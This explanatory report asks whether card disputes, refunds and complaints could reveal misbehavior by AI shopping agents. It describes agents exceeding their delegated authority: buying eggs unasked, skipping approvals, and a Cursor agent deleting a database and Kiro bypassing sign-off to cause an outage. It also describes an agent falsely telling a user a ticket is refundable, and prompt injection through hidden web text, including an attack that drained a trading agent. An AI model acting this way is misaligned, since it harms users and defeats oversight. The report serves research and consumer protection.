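# Consumer complaints and chargebacks as evidence about AI agent misbehavior

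## What are disputes, refunds and complaints, and why look to them for evidence about AI agents?

A person who regrets a card purchase can ask the merchant for a refund or challenge the charge with the bank that issued the card, which is called a dispute. If the bank takes the dispute to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard and reverses the payment, the reversal is called a chargeback. The buyer can also complain to a public body such as a consumer protection agency, and each of these steps leaves a record.

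AI agents now make some of the purchases behind such records. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking or cancelling. Agents sometimes misbehave, meaning that they deceive the user or do something other than what the user asked for or permitted, whether through a simple mistake or a tendency learned in training. The resulting refund requests, disputes and complaints might serve as a large collection of real cases of agent misbehavior. Whether they can depends on who writes these records, what goes into them and who keeps them.

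### Agents that can spend money

The main example in late 2026 is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay for things. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that users at launch had to be at least 18 and have a ChatGPT Pro subscription, a US address and an eligible US-issued card. OpenAI had already introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, 2025). It soon moved from that feature to helping people find and compare products, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (Inquisitr, 2026).

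ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every payment, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026). After a one-time card setup, every order brings up a screen showing the basket, the price and the card to be charged. The user must approve it with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, an early example of an intent record. The payment network issues a token only after this approval, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details.

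ChatGPT Wallet users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes with businesses. OpenAI's example, repeated in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), is a defective item, which is the merchant's fault. But if an agent picks the wrong item and the user approves it too quickly, the merchant has shipped what was ordered and the user has authorized the charge. OpenAI's example does not establish whether the card's protections cover this case.

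The approval step also keeps some errors out of the payment record. If a user notices the wrong size on the screen and declines, there is no charge to dispute. The remaining mistakes are those the user overlooked or could not see there. This may change. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, approving them in advance within limits on spending, category or period. More errors should then reach the card statement. It would also be harder to decide what counts as an error, since permission to spend $150 a week on groceries covers many different baskets.

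Meta's assistant Muse can also shop, though Amazon moved to block it almost immediately, according to Steele. United Airlines has announced that it will stop agents from booking tickets, and OpenAI warns that merchants' fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate agent purchases. Any collection of disputes would therefore overrepresent merchants that allow agents.

### From a bad purchase to arbitration

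Suppose a user asks an agent for a water filter that fits a certain refrigerator. The agent picks a filter for a similar model, and the user approves it without checking the part number. The filter arrives and does not fit.

The user might complain first to the agent's provider, through a support form or in the chat itself. The provider keeps the user's written complaint, probably along with the conversation that contains the original instruction. The provider may not be the one to pay a refund, since Wallet leaves returns and customer service to the merchant. For its own subscription and credit charges, OpenAI asks customers who have opened a bank dispute to tell support its status, and it will not issue a separate refund while the dispute is active (*Unrecognized ChatGPT or API credit purchase charges*). If a provider handled agent purchases the same way, its support file would note the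 bank dispute and so link two records held by different companies.

A refund request goes to the merchant, which keeps it with the order and delivery data, and many problems end there. The best figures come from *Chargebacks* (2026), a white paper that Mastercard sponsored and the research firm Javelin Strategy & Research produced. Javelin surveyed 100 chargeback executives at US card issuers and executives at 200 US subscription and e-commerce merchants. The merchants all had at least $100 million in yearly revenue, so the survey leaves out small shops. Javelin found that only a quarter of cardholders with a dispute contact the merchant before the bank. When they do, the merchant resolves 44% of cases by answering a question and 31% with a refund or replacement.

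Otherwise the user contacts the issuer, the bank that issued the card, often with one tap in a banking app. According to Visa's 2024 guidelines for merchants, the issuer may ask the cardholder for a detailed explanation and must then decide whether the cardholder has a right to dispute the charge. The issuer keeps this explanation on file, so its records are the most likely place on the payment side to find a statement like "my agent bought the wrong one."

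Under the rules in Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023), only an issuer that finds valid grounds can start a chargeback. The issuer files it under a reason code, the network's category for the complaint, and may attach documents. Mastercard's system usually first puts the chargeback on hold and alerts the acquirer, the merchant's bank, to give the merchant a chance to settle. Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle* calls this stage Collaboration. If the parties do not settle, the network moves all or part of the money from the acquirer to the issuer. The acquirer normally recovers it from the merchant's account.

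The merchant can answer with representment, which Stripe's *Chargeback arbitration* defines as the business's formal response and evidence against the chargeback. The merchant gathers the evidence and the acquirer files it. Mastercard calls this step "second presentment", and it moves the money back toward the merchant. In the filter case, the merchant would produce the order, the product page with the part number and the proof of delivery. When a customer denies a real purchase, merchants often rely instead on a login from a familiar internet address. That evidence may be weaker when an agent makes the purchase, because the agent runs on its provider's computers.

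If the issuer still disagrees, it files a pre-arbitration case. On Mastercard's network, an acquirer that ignores the case for 30 calendar days takes the loss. If the acquirer rejects the case, the issuer can escalate to arbitration, where Mastercard's staff decide the outcome and the losing bank has 45 days to appeal. Issuers and acquirers exchange documents through a shared system called Mastercom, so by this stage the network has a file with arguments from both banks. Visa's process depends on the type of dispute. For fraud and authorization disputes, the acquirer files the pre-arbitration case, according to process documents from the payment company Valitor, while processing errors and consumer disputes follow a separate route.

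Mastercard uses that file to decide which bank bears the loss, based on the merits of the filing and whether each side followed the rules. The agent and its provider are not parties to the dispute, so the outcome may not show whether the agent misbehaved. In the filter case, the merchant did nothing wrong, so a careful ruling would go against the cardholder even though the agent failed to do what the user asked. A researcher who kept only the disputes that cardholders won would exclude this case.

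The user can also complain to a public agency at any point. The user writes the complaint and the agency keeps it, and some agencies publish part of what they receive in complaint databases.

### How many disputes, and how few from agents

Javelin put the value of card payments that issuers charged back to merchants in 2025 at $34 billion. It took the figure from a Mastercard web page consulted in October of that year, so the total must have been partly a forecast. Another Mastercard-sponsored study, by the research firm Datos Insights, projected between $33 billion and $34 billion, according to TechRadar's *Businesses globally are set to lose $15 billion in 2025*. Datos also expected 114.4 million chargebacks in North America in 2025, according to Tearsheet's *With chargeback volume set to hit 324 million in 2028*.

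Most chargebacks are small, with a US average of $110 according to Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025*. Merchants told Javelin that each chargeback costs them an average of $128, made up of $82 in internal work and $46 in outside fees. The $110 and $128 averages cover different groups of merchants, but they suggest why a merchant might not contest a small chargeback, which leaves only the cardholder's side in the file.

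Agent purchases still account for a tiny share of chargebacks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but Wallet began with US Pro subscribers, a small subset of the nearly 100 million people who pay for any plan. As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 people each made ten agent purchases a year and 1% of those purchases ended in a chargeback, there would be 10,000 chargebacks a year, or about one in every 11,000 in North America.

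Nobody could pick these out by reading files at random, so the purchases need some kind of mark. One may be introduced anyway, to stop fraud filters from blocking agents. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI is asking merchants to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, and to work with their payment providers to identify agent purchases. If the mark were kept in the dispute file, researchers could also use it to find these cases.

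### The proposal, and three reasons for doubt

The proposal is to collect disputes, refunds and complaints about purchases made by AI agents, label each by whether and how the agent misbehaved, and study the labeled cases. No public collection of this kind appears to exist, so the case for building one relies on reasoning rather than data from one.

Disputes can provide some evidence about AI agents that tests may miss. People who test agents usually write the tasks themselves and have to guess what a user would mind. Cardholders who file disputes know what they wanted, had money at stake and minded enough to object. When the merchant contests the dispute, the file also contains evidence against the cardholder's claim. If agents come to handle even a modest share of shopping, a low dispute rate would still produce many thousands of cases, possibly including kinds of failure that no tester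 had thought to look for.

But the label may be wrong. The owner of the useless filter, the victim of a card thief and the buyer who has had second thoughts all want a refund from the bank, and their claims can look alike. Issuers have reason to be generous with all of them, since Javelin found that cardholders tend to use a card less after its issuer declines to refund them in full. It also found that almost 90% of disputes end in the cardholder's favor. Datos estimated that merchants would lose $15 billion to fraudulent chargebacks in 2025, over 40% of its projected total. Mastercard paid for that estimate, and it may be high, but even a much lower figure would mean that many disputes rest on false complaints.

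The issuer's files may also be missing most cases, because some users will catch the error on the approval screen, others will get a refund from the merchant, and others will decide that disputing the charge for a cheap filter is not worth an afternoon. Disputes don't show how many purchases agents made in total, so 10,000 disputes could mean that an agent is careless or just that many people use it.

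Access to the records is another problem. Mastercom serves issuers and acquirers, the provider holds the user's instruction, and the merchant holds the order. To establish that the agent, and not the user or the merchant, chose the wrong filter, a researcher would need to compare at least the instruction and the order. That means getting personal data from two companies, and the findings might make either one look bad.

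## What would count as agent misbehavior, and which records could prove it?

An agent misbehaves when it deceives its user or departs from what the user asked for or permitted, regardless of the cause or the size of the loss. An agent that books the wrong hotel has misbehaved even if the user ends up liking the place.

### Eight explanations for an unwanted purchase

The easiest cases to judge are breaches of a checkable instruction. Anyone with the receipt can tell whether an agent kept to "spend less than $300". It is harder to judge an agent that was asked for "a good hotel" and booked a noisy one. The agent may have misread a vague instruction, or the user may have tastes that no stranger could have guessed. Researchers could ask several people to judge such cases separately and keep those on which most agree, though this would exclude some real failures.

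An agent can also exceed its permission without breaking any stated instruction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card. He had asked only for information, and he probably hadn't thought to forbid a purchase. The charge would look like any other grocery order on his card statement.

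Deception is harder to define for software because nobody can observe an intention to mislead. An agent could instead be labeled deceptive if logs show that it told the user something false after receiving the correct information. An agent that repeats an airline's own wrong description of a fare has passed on an error rather than deceived the user.

A third party can manipulate the agent, for example by hiding instructions in the text of a web page (prompt injection). The resulting purchase counts as misbehavior because it differs from what the user asked for. But it should be labeled separately, because the agent might have handled the same request correctly without the manipulation.

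The agent is not at fault in the three remaining explanations. The merchant may have sent a broken item or refused a refund it owed, the user may regret a purchase that matched the request, or a thief may have used the card.

### What 695 recorded failures looked like

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the closest existing thing to a labeled collection of agent failures, using news coverage instead of disputes. They started with two public databases of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched these for 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles.

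The search produced 950 candidates after the team removed duplicates, and two team members checked them against the original news reports. They dropped 135 records that did not concern a real agent, 52 in which nothing had gone wrong, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between the agent and the people around it. The remaining 695 became the collection.

To develop the categories, the two researchers wrote a short description of what had broken down in each of 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds and ended with 12 "failure modes". To test the categories, the two researchers separately labeled 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the mode. Trained people can therefore apply such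 labels fairly consistently when they have a written account of what happened.

The most common mode, with 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. This mode, which includes the egg purchase, is the closest to agent misbehavior as defined above. In 224 incidents people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, and in 152 an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. Some of the other modes describe the user's position more than the agent's conduct. For example, in 60 incidents the user could see the failure but had no time to stop it, and in 42 nobody could properly repair the damage.

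All 12 modes appeared both when users took part in each step and when agents worked largely on their own. Wang and colleagues conclude that how a company deploys a model shapes its failures, so the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does between user checks. For example, if Operator had only been able to report what it found, the journalist would have received a list of eggs.

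These counts cannot show how often agents fail, and Wang and colleagues do not use them that way. The databases contain what journalists chose to cover, and about two thirds of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, many of them chatbots. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in total, though all 23 fit existing modes.

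A collection of disputes could follow the team in defining each mode by evidence in the source reports rather than guesses about a system's intent, and in letting one incident carry several labels. The team also lists facts that neither database records, including how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, whether anyone could undo the result and who bore the harm. Payment records might fill some of these gaps, because a completed chargeback at least establishes who ended up paying.

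### One ticket, six outcomes

Suppose a user asks an agent for a refundable airline ticket under $300. The table gives six things that might happen next.

| What happens | Did the agent misbehave? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a non-refundable ticket. | Yes, it breached a checkable instruction. | The original request and the fare conditions |
| The agent buys the right ticket and the user changes her mind. | No, this is regret. | The original request and the fare conditions, which match |
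| The airline cancels the flight and refuses a refund. | No, the merchant is at fault. | The fare conditions, the cancellation notice and the refusal |
| Hidden text on a website makes the agent add insurance. | Yes, after manipulation by a third party. | The page as the agent received it and a log of the agent's steps |
| A thief uses the card. | No, this is theft. | Login and device records, and the lack of any request from the user |
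| The agent buys a non-refundable ticket and says it is refundable. The user never finds out. | Yes, it breached the instruction, and it deceived her if it had seen the real conditions. | The agent's message, the fare conditions and a log of what the agent read |

A user who asked for a refundable ticket but got a non-refundable one and a user who changed her mind can both tell their banks that this is not the ticket they wanted. Both card statements show only an airline and an amount. The request and the fare conditions would distinguish the two cases, but the bank has neither unless somebody supplies them. "Refundable" can also be hard to check because one airline may return the whole price, another may keep a fee, and a third may offer only credit toward a later flight. If the agent bought a ticket that was refundable only as credit, reasonable people could disagree about whether it had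 followed the instruction.

When an airline cancels a flight that an agent booked, the agent has done its job and the dispute is between the passenger and the airline. A search for disputes over agent purchases would still return the case, so a researcher who counted every result as an agent failure would wrongly blame the agent.

Evidence of why the agent added the insurance can disappear, because whoever planted the hidden text can delete it the next day. If the provider did not save the page as the agent received it, the order will show only that the agent added something nobody requested. If the airline planted the text, it shares the blame as the merchant. Many travel sites also tick the insurance box in advance, hoping customers will overlook it. An agent that leaves the box ticked has made the same mistake as a careless customer and has hardly been manipulated.

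Wang and colleagues' collection includes more serious manipulation. An attacker who reached the control panel of a cryptocurrency trading agent used deceptive prompts to make it transfer about $106,200. In another case, customers of an office vending business run by Anthropic's Claude talked the agent into giving away stock, setting prices to zero and buying a live fish, and the business went broke after three weeks. A merchant's sales chatbot could use similar persuasion, and it would be hard to decide where ordinary selling ends and manipulation begins.

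A thief might type a stolen card number into a website without using the victim's agent, or might get into the victim's account and tell the agent to buy a ticket. In the second case, the agent obeys someone who appears to be its user. In both cases, the cardholder can truthfully tell the bank "I did not buy this". The journalist whose agent bought eggs without permission could have said the same, so a file containing only the cardholder's statement might not distinguish theft from an agent exceeding its permission.

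The user who wrongly believes her ticket is refundable has no reason to complain, so her case won't appear in any collection of complaints. She takes her flight, and the payment looks successful to the bank, the airline and probably the provider. To find cases like hers, somebody would have to examine undisputed purchases and compare what the agent told each user with what the merchant sold. News-based databases also miss errors that nobody notices, since someone eventually noticed even the 152 errors that Wang and colleagues class as undetected.

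### How an intent record works

The user's original request matters in most of these cases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that merchants, issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorized. An intent record, which stores what the user authorized, would supply some of this missing information.

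Mastercard and Google developed one design, Verifiable Intent, and released it as an open-source standard. It uses digital signatures, which show who approved a document and expose any later change to it. The record has up to three signed layers, according to a summary by Legal Context Protocol:

1. The issuer signs a credential that ties the user's identity to a card. This lasts about a year.
2. The user signs an authorization for the agent. It can contain limits on the amount, the kind of merchant, the period and the geographic area.
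3. If the agent is shopping on its own, it signs a record of what it did. This lasts about five minutes.

The standard has two modes, according to its official description on the software index Ecosyste.ms. In "immediate" mode, the user reviews and confirms the final purchase, the agent only passes it on, and the record stops at the second layer. In "autonomous" mode, the user sets limits in advance, and the agent chooses the product and prepares the checkout. According to Legal Context Protocol, the user's authorization lasts about 15 minutes in immediate mode and between 24 hours and 30 days in autonomous mode.

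In the ticket example, the user could sign an authorization for one purchase of up to $300 from an airline within a week. Three days later, the agent would find a flight and sign the details of the purchase. Comparing those details with the user's limits would immediately show that a $340 ticket was over the limit. Issuers, networks and merchants can each make this check without relying on a company's private logs, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

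The check can catch only violations of limits that the user signed. A non-refundable $280 ticket from a permitted airline satisfies limits on amount, merchant, period and area. The check would catch the agent's error only if the signed authorization also specified "refundable", or an equivalent, in a form that software could compare with the order. The same applies to a part number, a clothing size or an allergy.

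The layers contain smaller signed statements called mandates, each covering one aspect of the purchase, such as the checkout details or the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also uses mandates. Google released AP2 in September 2025 with contributions from American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and others, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. The designers' overview of AP2 argues that existing payment systems assume a human is dealing directly with a merchant's website or a payment app, and it raises the question of what proof would show that a user authorized an agent to make a particular purchase.

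AP2 launched with three mandates that together answer this question. For purchases made while the user is away, the user signs an intent mandate, which sets out what the agent may buy and under what conditions. When the user is present, the merchant and then the user sign the contents of the basket, creating a cart mandate. A payment mandate shows the network and the issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The payment mandate may be the most useful for research, because it could distinguish agent purchases from millions of ordinary ones. Kaushik describes Verifiable Intent as a natural fit with AP2, though it can also work without AP2.

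Mastercard wants people to use these records in disputes. Its chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, said that when something goes wrong "everyone needs facts — not guesswork", Fintech News Singapore reported. But the official description of Verifiable Intent lists dispute resolution as out of scope. The standard specifies how to create and check the record, and card networks would have to decide separately how much weight to give it against a cardholder's or merchant's other evidence.

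Verifiable Intent also uses selective disclosure to limit what each party sees. A merchant might receive proof that the user authorized the purchase without learning the user's maximum price. This protects users, since a merchant that knew about the $300 limit could charge $299. But a researcher with only one company's files might therefore lack the part of the record that shows the error.

Other groups have begun to ask for similar records. EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card payment standards, released a draft framework on 1 September 2026 and asked for comments by the end of the month. The draft focuses on card purchases in which the user's intent has to remain valid over time (EMVCo, 2026).

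Three weeks later, six banks called for an auditable record of agent purchases. They wanted it to cover what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted and what happened before and after payment (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). The group included NatWest and Bank of America (Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The banks feared that agent shopping was outpacing consumer protections and could expose card details (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026).

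The banks are asking for more than a signed spending limit. Records from before the payment could include the pages the agent read and the choices it rejected, and records from afterward could include the agent's report to the user. With both, an investigator could settle the insurance case and the false promise of a refund. Banks also have a financial reason to want this evidence, because they handle the disputes and sometimes bear the loss. Agent providers would have to supply much of it.

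### American Express's offer to pay for agent errors

American Express has gone furthest toward making agent error a formal category of claim. Its tools for companies that build shopping agents include Intent Intelligence, which records what the cardholder wants to buy to help approve payments and handle disputes. According to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), the service is meant to verify the cardholder's intent before the agent completes a purchase. Luke Gebb, who heads innovation at American Express, gave American Banker the example of an instruction to buy a product if it costs less than $300. A second service, still in development in spring 2026, would add details of the shopping basket.

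American Express could use the intent and the basket to compare what the user wanted with what the agent bought, and it plans to do so for a benefit called Amex Agent Purchase Protection. The terms published by May 2026 in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit the benefit to US credit cards that the company issues itself. The agent must be registered with American Express, use its tools, and have sent the company the cardholder's authenticated intent.

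Eligible errors include purchases that deviate from that intent. The cardholder must first try to return the item where possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. The company may refuse fraudulent claims and claims where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, with "best" and "really nice" as its examples.

Under these terms, the user with the non-refundable ticket should have a good claim if her authenticated intent included the word "refundable", but the user who changed her mind should not. The unwanted insurance also appears to qualify because it departs from the user's intent, although the terms do not mention manipulation. A user who asked for "the best flight under $300" could probably claim for a $340 ticket but not for a connection in the middle of the night.

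Paid claims would be unusually good research data. To approve one, American Express would have to find that the purchase differed from an authenticated instruction, which is very close to the label a researcher needs. The outcome of an ordinary chargeback, by contrast, may not depend on the agent's conduct. Paid claims would still leave out unregistered agents, vague requests and errors that the merchant fixed by accepting a return.

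No such collection seems to exist yet. The May terms describe the protection as something for "the future", with full conditions to follow, even though Gebb had told American Banker that "we're standing behind the agents". ChatGPT Wallet became the first product to use the American Express tools in November 2026. On 4 December, when the company began extending it from Pro to Plus subscribers, Apetrei (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that purchases carry the benefits and protections of the card used. There is no public sign that the separate protection for agent errors has taken effect, and American Express does not appear to have released any claims figures.

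### Why the agent erred, and who let it through

Even a complete intent record would show only that the purchase differed from the instruction, not why. Suppose the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $280, contrary to the user's instruction. It may have misread a table of fares, a mistake it would rarely repeat. Or it may have learned in training that completed purchases score better than reports of failure, so it buys the nearest match whenever it can't find what the user wanted. The intent record would be identical in both cases, but the second is more worrying because the agent will do the same thing to many other users.

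The agent's logs could help to distinguish a misreading from a tendency to finish the task even when the agent can't meet the user's conditions. If the logs show that a refundable ticket was on the page, a misreading becomes more likely. If no refundable ticket under $300 existed, the agent should have stopped and told the user, and its failure to do so is consistent with such a tendency. One log cannot establish a tendency, but the provider could run the same model on the same request and saved pages a few hundred times. An error that appeared in most of the runs would be hard to dismiss as a slip.

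The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues report that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, and afterward wrote "I violated every principle I was given". The statement agrees with other evidence that the agent did something wrong, but a language model can produce a plausible confession without access to what caused the action. A dataset should therefore record the cause as unknown unless someone has tested it.

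User approval is also a problem, because a user in a hurry may confirm a ticket on ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen without noticing that it is non-refundable. Wang and colleagues warn that people can end up approving actions without reviewing them. They also found that an agent may skip the approval step, that the step may be missing for the one action that matters, or that the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve. For example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must sign off on changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

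For purchases, a signed approval can hide the agent's error. In Verifiable Intent's immediate mode, the user signs the final purchase. If the agent put a non-refundable ticket in the basket and the user confirmed it, the authorization matches the order, and her earlier request for a refundable ticket may be recorded only in the chat. An investigator who had only the signed record would conclude that the agent did as it was told. The American Express terms have a similar problem because they do not specify whether "authenticated purchase intent" means the user's first instruction or the basket she later approved. She has a claim under the first reading but probably not under the second.

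How much the user's approval counts should depend on what the screen showed. If it showed a flight and a price but no fare conditions, she never really approved a non-refundable ticket. If "non-refundable" appeared in large type above the button, she missed a fair chance to stop the purchase, but the agent had still departed from her request. A researcher could record the agent's error and the user's oversight separately if someone had kept both the original request and a copy of the screen.

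## How do card networks code disputes, and where would an agent's error appear?

Card networks designed their reason codes, which Visa calls dispute conditions, to settle which bank bears a loss. No code covers a purchase in which the merchant made no mistake but the buyer's agent chose badly, so the agent's error either appears under another code or doesn't enter the dispute system.

### The four families of codes

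Both networks sort disputes into four families. The table lists the codes that matter most for online purchases.

| Family | Visa | Mastercard | What the issuer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10.4 | 4837 | The cardholder neither made nor permitted the purchase. Visa's 10.4 is for purchases without the physical card, such as those online. |
| Authorization | 11.1 to 11.3 | 4808 | The merchant did not properly obtain the issuer's approval for the charge. |
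| Processing errors | 12.1 to 12.7 | 4834 | Something went wrong in handling the payment, such as a wrong amount or a double charge. |
| Consumer disputes | 13.1, 13.3, 13.7 and others | 4853 | The merchant did not deliver, sent something defective or different from its description, or withheld a refund after a cancellation. |

The word "authorization" is confusing here because the authorization family covers charges that lack the bank's approval, not the cardholder's. For example, a merchant might push through a charge that the issuer declined. An agent that spends money without its user's permission normally has the bank's approval, so a researcher would find very few such cases under 4808. They are more likely to be under 4837, which Mastercard calls "no cardholder authorization" and treats as fraud.

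An agent can also cause what looks like a processing error. Suppose it gets no response from a slow checkout page, tries again and buys two tickets. The cardholder sees two identical charges and reports a duplicate. But the airline received two orders and can show two bookings, so the claim should fail. Someone reading the file would probably conclude that the cardholder was confused.

Visa's consumer disputes are the most informative family because each kind of complaint has its own code. Code 13.1 covers goods or services that never arrived, 13.3 covers defective or misdescribed ones, and 13.7 covers cancelled or returned ones. Mastercard once had separate codes for some of these complaints, including 4855 for goods not provided and 4860 for refunds not credited, but it merged them into 4853. The 2023 Mastercard guide puts "not as described, defective, or not provided" in a single entry.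 The code alone can therefore separate an undelivered parcel from an unsuitable one on Visa's network but not on Mastercard's.

### The issuer picks the code

The cardholder describes the problem and the issuer chooses the code. Under Mastercard's rules, each ground for a chargeback has its own minimum requirements, deadline and supporting documents, and an issuer that picks the wrong ground can lose a case it might otherwise have won. The issuer therefore has reason to choose the ground that best fits the rules, even if it doesn't describe what caused the problem.

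When an agent buys a water filter that does not fit the user's refrigerator, the dispute code may depend on what her bank asks. If the bank asks what is wrong with the product, she'll answer that it doesn't fit, and the bank may file the case as "not as described". If the bank's app first asks whether she made the purchase, she might truthfully answer no, and the bank would file the case as fraud. The bank might also refund a small amount at its own expense, and then the network receives no code.

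Cardholders can learn which reasons win disputes. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that a consumer who dislikes an agent's choice has an incentive to describe it as a failure of delivery or acceptance, because US credit card law recognizes those complaints. Even an honest consumer with a useless filter will pick the closest reason on a form that offers four.

Banks may not handle these cases consistently either. FBT Gibbons, another law firm, points out in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* that banks must classify disputes over agent purchases without clear guidance on cases where the customer did authorize the agent but the agent may have exceeded that authority. The firm advises banks to check whether their staff currently treat such a case as an unauthorized payment, a billing dispute or a chargeback under some network code. If two banks classify these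 cases differently, their dispute figures could differ even if their customers' agents behaved the same way.

A code is best read as the issuer's legal argument for getting the money back.

### The six tickets under the codes

This table shows six different outcomes of a user's request for a refundable airline ticket under $300. The dispute codes do little to distinguish them. The placements are inferences from the general conditions for each code, since neither network has published guidance for these cases.

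| What happens | Most likely code | How the claim would probably fare |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a non-refundable ticket. | Visa 13.7 or Mastercard 4853, after the user cancels and the airline keeps the money | Badly, if the airline disclosed the fare conditions |
| The agent buys the right ticket and the user changes her mind. | Usually none, because the airline refunds her. If she goes straight to the bank, 13.7 or 4853 | Badly, if she never asked the airline for the refund |
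| The airline cancels the flight and refuses a refund. | Visa 13.1 or Mastercard 4853 | Well |
| Hidden text on a website makes the agent add insurance. | 13.7 or 4853 for part of the price; 10.4 or 4837 if a separate insurer charged the card and the user does not recognize it | Uncertain |
| A thief uses the card. | Visa 10.4 or Mastercard 4837 | Well |
| The agent buys a non-refundable ticket and says it is refundable. The user never finds out. | None | There is no claim |

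Mastercard's code 4853 could include disputes over an agent's error, a user's regret, a manipulated purchase and an airline's refusal to pay. Visa's codes would separate the airline's refusal but group the other three together. The fraud codes mix thefts with purchases that an agent made without permission, such as the journalist's eggs, and with insurance that a user doesn't recognize.

The agent did nothing wrong in the two strongest claims in the table. This is because a cardholder wins a chargeback by showing that a thief used the card or that the merchant failed to meet its obligations, and an agent's mistake usually involves neither. The losing disputes would include the non-refundable ticket, along with many from cardholders who simply regret a purchase.

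The first row also raises a question that did not arise under the networks' rules before. A merchant can defend a cancellation claim by showing that it disclosed its refund policy at the time of purchase, but it is unclear whether an airline has disclosed its fare conditions to the cardholder if only the agent read the page. Goodwin advises merchants to show their terms to the user before the agent completes the purchase, which suggests that the firm would not want to rely on the agent having seen them. If a bank took the view that showing the terms to the agent was not enough, it could win the case for its customer, and the file would then record inadequate disclosure by the merchant. The code would not show that the agent had read the conditions and bought the ticket anyway.

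Some errors fit none of the codes well. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight within every limit the user set, but with a one-hour connection in which she must clear customs and check her bags again. The airline sold the ticket it described. The user could argue that her request implied a usable connection and that the purchase was therefore unauthorized, but the dispute would then fall in the same category as a purchase made with a stolen card.

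### Deadlines and the merchant's evidence

Issuers generally have 120 days to file fraud and consumer disputes with Visa or Mastercard. For authorization disputes, the limit is generally 75 days at Visa and 90 at Mastercard. If goods or services never arrived, the period can start at the expected delivery date, which matters for a flight booked six months ahead. An agent's error can take longer to notice than a merchant's. A user may discover that the agent bought a non-refundable ticket only when her plans change, and by then it may be too late to dispute the charge.

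If the issuer files in time, the merchant can answer with representment. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), from a software vendor's blog, lists the evidence merchants usually send in response to fraud claims under 10.4 and 4837, including the authorization log, the device and internet address used to place the order, the results of address and security code checks, and proof of shipping. Evidora argues that when an agent makes the purchase, this evidence can show that the agent acted, but often not that a human gave the agent permission.

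Visa has a more formal test for fraud claims under 10.4, called Compelling Evidence 3.0. It introduced the test in 2023 to stop cardholders from disputing their own purchases as fraud. The merchant must find at least two purchases made on the same card 120 to 365 days before the dispute that the cardholder did not report as fraud. These must share at least two details with the disputed purchase, from among the customer's account name, delivery address, IP address and device. At least one must be the IP address or device. If the merchant meets the test, the issuer can't make it bear the loss as fraud.

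If the journalist with the unwanted eggs had ordered groceries through Instacart for years and then disputed the eggs as fraud, the account name and delivery address would match his earlier orders. Whether the merchant passed the test would then depend on where the agent ran, even if the agent did exactly the same thing. An agent working in the journalist's own browser would share his device and internet address, so the merchant would win and he would look, from the file, like a customer who had denied a genuine order. An agent running on its provider's computers would have a different device and internet address, and the merchant could fail the test even though it had dealt with the right customer.

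The test could also make the opposite error as people use agents for longer. If a provider sends many customers' orders through the same IP addresses, a matching address may show only that two orders came from that provider. The test would then rely mostly on the other matching detail to identify the customer.

Some of these cases end before anyone files a dispute. Visa's Order Insight service shows transaction details to banks so that cardholders can recognize legitimate charges. In April 2026 Visa announced that merchants could use Compelling Evidence 3.0 within this service. Visa was also piloting a tool that uses generative AI to write merchants' representments and predicts their chances of winning. If merchants contest mainly the disputes they are likely to win, those disputes will be overrepresented among the files with evidence from both sides. Researchers would want to know the predicted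 odds as well as the outcome, since without them they could mistake a merchant's decision not to contest a dispute for an admission of fault.

### What Visa's agent rules ask of the cardholder

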